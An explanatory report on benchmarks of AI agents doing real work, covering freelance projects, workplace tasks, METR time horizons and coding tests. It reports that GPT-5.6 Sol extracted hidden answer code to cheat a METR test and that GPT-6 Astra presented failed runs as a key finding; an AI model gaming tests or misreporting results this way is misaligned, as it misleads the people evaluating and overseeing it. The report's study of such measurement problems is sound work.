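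Reviewers agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Reviewers spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each judgment, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

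Manus, a commercial agent, did best of the six agents in the first round, with an automation rate of 2.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7 percent. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones. Of the work that agents delivered, 35.7 percent was incomplete and 17.6 percent had problems such as corrupted or empty files. In one case, an agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for an eight-minute one.

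One project that passed was a web data visualisation made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model could do the whole project by writing code, which language models are good at. Agents did much worse when they had to look at or listen to their own work to find mistakes, as an architect or game developer does.

One task was to redesign an engagement ring, replacing its emerald-cut stone with a marquise cut (a pointed oval), and to deliver the design as a 3D model and as photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the design as finished work.

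### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Fable 5's July score was revised to 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the original figure of 16.1 percent, which was published when the model had attempted only 218 of the projects. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6 percent. In the same round, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent.

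The November figure of 41.3 percent deserves less confidence than the July results, which the Center for AI Safety published itself. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the figure from comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a company has an interest in a high score for its own new model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. Outsiders also can't inspect most of the projects, because the developers keep 230 of them private so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

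If the November figure is right, the best score has doubled about every three months. That can't continue much longer, since two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. Hinchcliffe also warns that the result doesn't mean AI could eliminate 41.3 percent of the world's jobs.

### How much of the gain came from better models

A score on the index depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The testers improved the harness a great deal between the first round and July 2026. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had one hour for each project and few relevant programs installed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety, they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for 3D design, video, audio and documents.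 The testers ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

The testers also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, compares them with the brief, and lists what a demanding client would object to. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The testers allowed $50 of computing per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (a unit of text). They say the critic improved results and made larger budgets more useful. The $150 limit is not far below the $200 that a client paid for the median project, which affects whether an employer would save money.

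The Center for AI Safety doesn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the models, but some evidence suggests that the models mattered a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent, even though it already had the longer time limit and a wider choice of software. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 later ran in the same harness, with the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but much of that went to its higher prices.

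The harness may still hold the models back. Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents have to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. A freelancer limited to those alternatives might also do worse.

### Why people still have to judge the work

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace them. The judge, an agent, opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed work from four earlier models at the same rate as the human reviewers, 3.3 percent. Then they tried it on two newer models.

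| Model | Work accepted by people | Work accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. With other reasonable settings, the factors were about 3 and 2.5. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it may be useful for telling which of two models is better, but it is a poor guide to how much work either can do.

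A bathroom design job shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan with measurements and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. Agents are still bad at operating 3D software, so an AI judge is likely to miss the same problems the AI worker failed to fix. The critic agent presumably has this weakness too.

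The judge worked on the older models because the researchers had tuned it to them. Those models often delivered empty files or eight-second videos, which are easy to reject. As models improve, their mistakes probably become harder to spot, and a judge tuned to the old mistakes misses more of the new ones. OpenAI found a smaller gap on its own benchmark, GDPval, where an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

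### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Freelancers usually get a brief that contains most of what they need, while employees have to find out more for themselves, including what their employer considers good work. Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, who know what standard they would apply to a colleague.

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his own tasks. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch later expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the planning of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new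 employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

Epoch marked the results against a list of requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

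One reason is that the requirements are not equally important. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this could earn credit for working code, a clear write-up and tidy charts even though its main conclusion was wrong.

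Another reason is that a finished report must meet every requirement, just as a job involves doing all of its tasks. An AI with an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 1.3 percent of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Mistakes in real work are not independent, but an AI can easily meet a high share of requirements on average and still finish very few reports.

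The employer also doesn't know in advance which third of the requirements the AI has missed, so someone who knows enough to have done the work has to check everything. Some other tests account for this risk in their scoring. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments in which one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the whole assignment's score on the main measure to zero.

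The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, designed a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer made a simple one. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

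However, Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable version in one try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the test will understate progress. Eleven tasks at a single research organisation are also a very small sample of office work.

### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

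OpenAI's GDPval covers more occupations than the other tests. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote that complies with World Health Organization standards. The tasks take professionals an average of seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's in a blind test and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

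Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best GDPval result as of February 2026. It won 60 percent of the comparisons and tied 14 percent, so experts preferred the human's work 26 percent of the time. These percentages don't show how bad the losing work was, and an employer might care more about a few disastrous reports than about many slightly better ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* treats GDPval as a warning about benchmarks in general, because models caught up with industry experts soon after its release while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. That effect also depends on adoption, though.

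GDPval has two successors. OpenAI uses one of them, GDPval v2, internally, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't show how often either model matches a professional. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the other, GDPval-AA, on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. An AI judge compares the models' work, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players by whom they beat. Fable 5 had the highest rating in June 2026, at 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The comparison includes no human work, so it can't show whether a model has reached a professional standard.

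APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks, which average about two hours, and the developers used language models to make them harder. Brand and Burnham aren't sure how representative the tasks remained after that. The agent works in a deliberately messy set of files, with duplicates, unfinished projects and documents about other clients. In one task, it has to work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. This is simpler than judging a ring, so the judge probably makes smaller mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30 percent.

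Agents' Last Exam consists of professional assignments that take several steps. It appears to be the test described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, built that test from the assignments of working professionals, and agents completed about one in four. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said they wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In June 2026, Fable 5 passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*.

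The most recent results come from OpenAI and use partial credit, so they have the same problem as Epoch's 65 percent. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had substituted for Fable.

| Test | Run by | Work | Judged by | Best reported score |
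|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 freelance projects, many of them visual or audio | People, against a professional's work | 41.3% (November 2026, published by Anthropic) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI | 11 tasks from one research organisation | Epoch's standard for employees | 65% of requirements, no task at full standard (October 2026) |
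| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% wins and ties (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | AI, against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Apparently UC Berkeley | Assignments from working professionals | Full or partial completion | About 1 in 4 completed |

### Why one model gets such different scores

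In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index and 30 percent on APEX-Agents, and Epoch thought it would probably score above 74 percent on GDPval. The model was the same each time, so the gaps must come from differences between the tests.

The biggest difference is probably in what the model has to produce. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document or spreadsheet, and about 90 percent of APEX-Agents tasks end in a written answer. The Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, videos, images and music, which AI handles less well than text. The length of the work seems to matter less than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that, unlike in coding, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professional longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe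 a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

The tests also differ in how much the model has to find out and in what counts as success. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files a task requires, while an agent on APEX-Agents has to work out which files matter. A model can win on GDPval by being slightly better than a professional on average, but it can fail Epoch's test even if it does most of the work well.

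Harnesses add further noise. APEX-Agents gives the model 79 tools, many of which only repackage ordinary programming tools it could have used directly, and Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding agent would do better. Testers also differ in how they handle refusals. Anthropic built Fable 5 to decline some requests that its safety filters flag, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that a tester can count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index.

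Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points and GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which puts GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Each company published the comparison that favoured its own model.

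In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a government list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the most advanced models to be worth paying for, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but leaving out ordinary work makes the test less useful for a threshold based on the share of all jobs, which includes such work even if people would pay little for an expensive model to do it.

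### Whether self-contained tasks can show that AI can do a job

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could take over a profession. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. People at work ask what the client really wants, show drafts and revise them after feedback. They also have to consider their company's policies, its strategy and what else is happening. The tests leave this out because it is difficult to standardise. Brand and Burnham expect that if models mastered the tests, workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

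The results from November 2026 fit this argument. Fable 5.2 reportedly completed 41.3 percent of self-contained freelance projects, but it met Epoch's standard on none of the tasks that came with the messier context a new employee would have. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests also differ in subject, size and strictness, and Epoch had already removed a task that AI could do.

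The main reply is that the gains have been very fast. In February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent, Brand and Burnham thought it reasonable to expect that models would take longer to master it than the other two tests. If Anthropic's figure is right, that score rose tenfold in nine months. Models are also getting better at operating ordinary software, which the Center for AI Safety considers one of their weakest skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about twice as long per task.

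Mazeika and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have many of the general skills that people use to learn new work. A calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took next. An AI with those general skills might also learn to deal with clients and colleagues. But the researchers accept that an agent with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the kinds of work they left out of the test.

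Fast progress makes it risky to assume that models will remain bad at the tasks they fail today. But Brand and Burnham's objection still applies, because a rising score on self-contained projects doesn't show how quickly models are improving at work that isn't self-contained. Epoch's tests are better evidence of that, and they have shown less change so far. Models failed all of Ho's tasks in February, and by October Epoch had partly automated one step in making charts.

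The index also covers only part of the economy. If Blinder's 22 to 29 percent is roughly the share of American jobs that people can do remotely, AI that could do 41.3 percent of those jobs could do 9 to 12 percent of all jobs. Even that estimate would be too high, because completing 41.3 percent of a selection of projects is much easier than doing 41.3 percent of jobs from beginning to end.

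## Software development

Researchers have probably tested AI on software development more thoroughly than on any other occupation. Agents can now work by themselves for hours on programming problems that have a clear right answer, and Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its code. Agents are less reliable at three other parts of a developer's job: deciding what to build, judging whether code is good enough to keep, and changing complicated systems that people already depend on.

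### How a coding agent works

A developer finds out what users or managers want, designs a solution, writes the code, tests it, gets colleagues to review it, releases it, and keeps the system running. These steps seldom happen in order, because a failed test can show that the design was wrong, and a fault in the live system can show that nobody understood what the users wanted.

Coding agents do part of this work in a loop. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers tax twice. Someone gives the agent a description of the fault and access to the shop's code. The model searches for the part that calculates tax, reads it and proposes an edit. The harness makes the edit, runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results, and returns the results to the model with any error messages. If a test fails, the model proposes another edit.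 The loop ends when the model judges the work finished or the budget runs out. The agent then usually submits a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review and merge into the main copy of the code.

The loop works well because an agent can try dozens of wrong fixes without charging any customers. But the result is only as good as the tests. If none of them covers customers abroad, the agent may fix the fault for domestic customers and introduce a new one for foreign customers. The agent also cannot learn from a test whether the shop should display prices with or without tax.

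Automatic checking also makes the models easier to train. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article from MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So we should expect agents to be better at the parts of a developer's job that a computer can check.

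### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. If a model's 50 percent time horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

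METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation gets its human completion times. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

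The contractors are new to the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code well. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in everyday work. When nobody has completed a task, METR usually has to estimate its length. METR (2026) later found that about 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates within a factor of four.

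Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Let t be the time the task takes a person, h the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β a number that sets how steeply the curve falls. The probability of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The equation is easier to understand when written as odds:

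p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

When the task is as long as the model's horizon, the odds are one to one. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two reduces the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. We can also turn the equation round to find the length of task at which a model reaches any given probability:

t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, illustrates the curve's shape, although newer models have much longer horizons. On METR's older set of tasks, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of four to one, so (289 ÷ 27)^β = 4, and β is about 0.585. A 90 percent chance means odds of nine to one, so the horizon at 90 percent is 289 × (1/9)^(1/0.585), or roughly 7 minutes.

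| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds, according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

An employer who can tolerate one failure in ten could therefore trust this model only with very short tasks, even though it sometimes completes a full day's work. Because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the model can remain unreliable on tasks of ordinary length even after a large increase in its 50 percent horizon.

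The 7-minute figure is rough, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the assumption held up fairly well. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model may also be about as reliable on a 27-minute task as on a 7-minute one.

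Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's method fits these failures by making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80 percent horizon but raises the 50 percent one. Commenters in the online discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* suggested that this might have raised Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon. METR tested the effect on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

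A 50 percent horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model can do can give it those and leave the others to people.

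### Why the latest readings are unreliable

The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The new set also raised the estimated horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, though the model had not changed. In March, METR corrected a statistical error, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

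Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR estimated the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "at least 16 hours".

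METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, mainly because it has so few tasks of that length. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. None takes more than 30. A few tasks can therefore change a model's score a great deal. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of problem they contain. Most of the difference came from tasks in which the agent tries to improve a measurable result, such as the performance of a small AI model. These tasks are especially well suited to trial and error because the agent can see after each attempt whether the result improved.

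Cheating caused even more trouble in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to raise its score. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure seems the most relevant to employment, because a developer who got a program through its tests by reading the answers would not have done the job.

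METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with a new set in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

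METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, like the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so even a reliable measurement of eight hours would not show that AI can do a developer's full day of work. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

### Why two popular coding tests lost their standing

SWE-bench Verified was long the usual test of coding agents. It gives an agent a real bug report from a public software project and checks the repair with tests that the agent can't see. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 percent, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models. Several models score more than 96 percent, so the test can't distinguish between them.

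The benchmark also had more serious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so at least 16 percent of all its problems were flawed. A model that had not seen the original fixes would probably fail many of these, because the tests check for details that the instructions omit. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Scores near 97 percent may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

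Changes to the harness also made scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026, and that important models performed significantly better when retested.

Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder than the older test, and its solutions change an average of 107.4 lines of code in 4.1 files. Most leading models scored over 70 percent on the older test, but all the models Scale tried did much worse on this one. To make the tasks fair, human experts wrote a clear statement of each problem and a list of requirements. This was sensible for a test of programming, but it meant that people had already worked out what was wanted.

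An automatic test can also accept code that works but is so confusing, or so unlike the rest of the project, that the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a rival test called FrontierCode to measure this. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims that the test's false positive rate, meaning how often it passes work it should reject, is 81 percent lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Cognition has an interest in promoting its test, but its criticism agrees with METR's finding that agents look worse when people judge the whole result. By November, Anthropic's main table of results for Fable 5.2 included FrontierCode and another new test, FrontierSWE, but neither version of SWE-bench.

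### Results on the newer tests

FrontierCode uses real problems from public software projects. More than 20 experienced maintainers helped write the tasks, each of which took over 40 hours of effort, and defined what they would merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks, but Anthropic's latest figures are for version 2.0.

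FrontierSWE tests longer pieces of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the 34 tasks include rewriting Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, in another programming language, and training a model to forecast the weather. An agent has up to 20 hours for each task and gets a score between 0 and 100 percent. The overall score is the average over five attempts at every task, so a score of 70 percent doesn't mean the agent finished 70 percent of the tasks.

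| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so Anthropic chose the tests, and the figures leave out GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the improvement since Fable 5.1 is large for about ten weeks, and it is larger on FrontierCode, where the agent has to meet a maintainer's standards. If that continues, code quality may soon stop being a major obstacle.

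Results on other tests are more mixed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them in his newsletter, thezvi. Fable 5.2 scored 67.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, only slightly better than Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent. On ProgramBench, it scored 85.6 percent, below both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2 percent.

### How much code AI writes at AI companies

Companies' own reports are the main evidence on how they use coding agents. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In October 2024, Google said AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which its engineers then reviewed.

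Such figures measure AI's share of the code, which can be much larger than its share of a developer's job. If an engineer spends a morning working out what to change and Claude then writes all 200 lines in two minutes, Claude has written 100 percent of the code. The figure can also rise because AI writes more code than a person would. If a developer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400 lines of simple tests, AI writes 80 percent of the code but has replaced none of the developer's work.

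Anthropic has also tried to measure who is in charge of the work. In its R&D Automation Index, it estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which calls for caution because the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index passed far more work than people did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic now improves its models almost twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic researchers told METR they mainly use AI as an assistant.

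OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. In October, agents still could not complete more than half of the shorter tasks without help, although even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June had it succeeding half the time on tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours.

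Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this gap as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He argues that automatically marked tests select the tidiest problems, and that the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. The gap is real, but OpenAI's figures are hard to compare over time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rate doubled in seven months, which is already fast, and it would understate the progress if staff gave agents harder work.

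OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about four times what an average American software developer earns in a day, although OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and its researchers earn much more than average. When the company asked 101 employees what they would hypothetically give up to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff.

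### Two large projects

Agents have also completed projects that would have taken a team of people a long time. Porting Bun, a popular Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust took 11 days. Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old version already defines what the new one should do. Agents can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, which gives them the quick feedback that makes the loop effective.

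A project in which Fable 5.2 built an operating system left more decisions to the agents. An engineer at Anthropic gave the model an empty folder and asked for a prototype. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. If 1,000 agents had worked throughout, their combined working time would be about 22 years. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives the same account, also based on Anthropic's announcement.

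The project shows that agents can now divide up a very large programming task and fit the pieces together. It is weaker evidence that they can do the job of maintaining a commercial operating system. Maintainers have to support many different machines, fix security holes quickly, and, unlike the builders of a prototype, avoid breaking programs that customers already use. Anthropic also chose which project to publicise, so we can't tell from this success how often similar attempts would fail.

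### More code and a little more software

If agents did most of a developer's work, we would expect companies to release much more software. Studies of output show large increases in programming activity and smaller ones in later stages of development. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is closer to finished work than a line of code, but it can be large or trivial, and a developer can split one change into several.

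Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. A release also needs design, review and agreement about what to include, so these soon become the slow steps when coding gets faster. A 30 percent rise in output is what we would expect if AI had removed about 23 percent of the work that goes into a release (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3). This is only a rough guide, because developers may have spent some of the time they saved on larger or better releases.

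The lack of extra downloads is more ambiguous. The new software may not be very good, or people may already have most of the software they want. In the second case, an agent could be excellent at making software and still have little effect on how much of it people use, so the lack of downloads would not be evidence about what AI can do.

In an early 2025 experiment, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI made them 19 percent slower. The developers thought it had made them faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust productivity surveys, such as the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls as very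 weak evidence.

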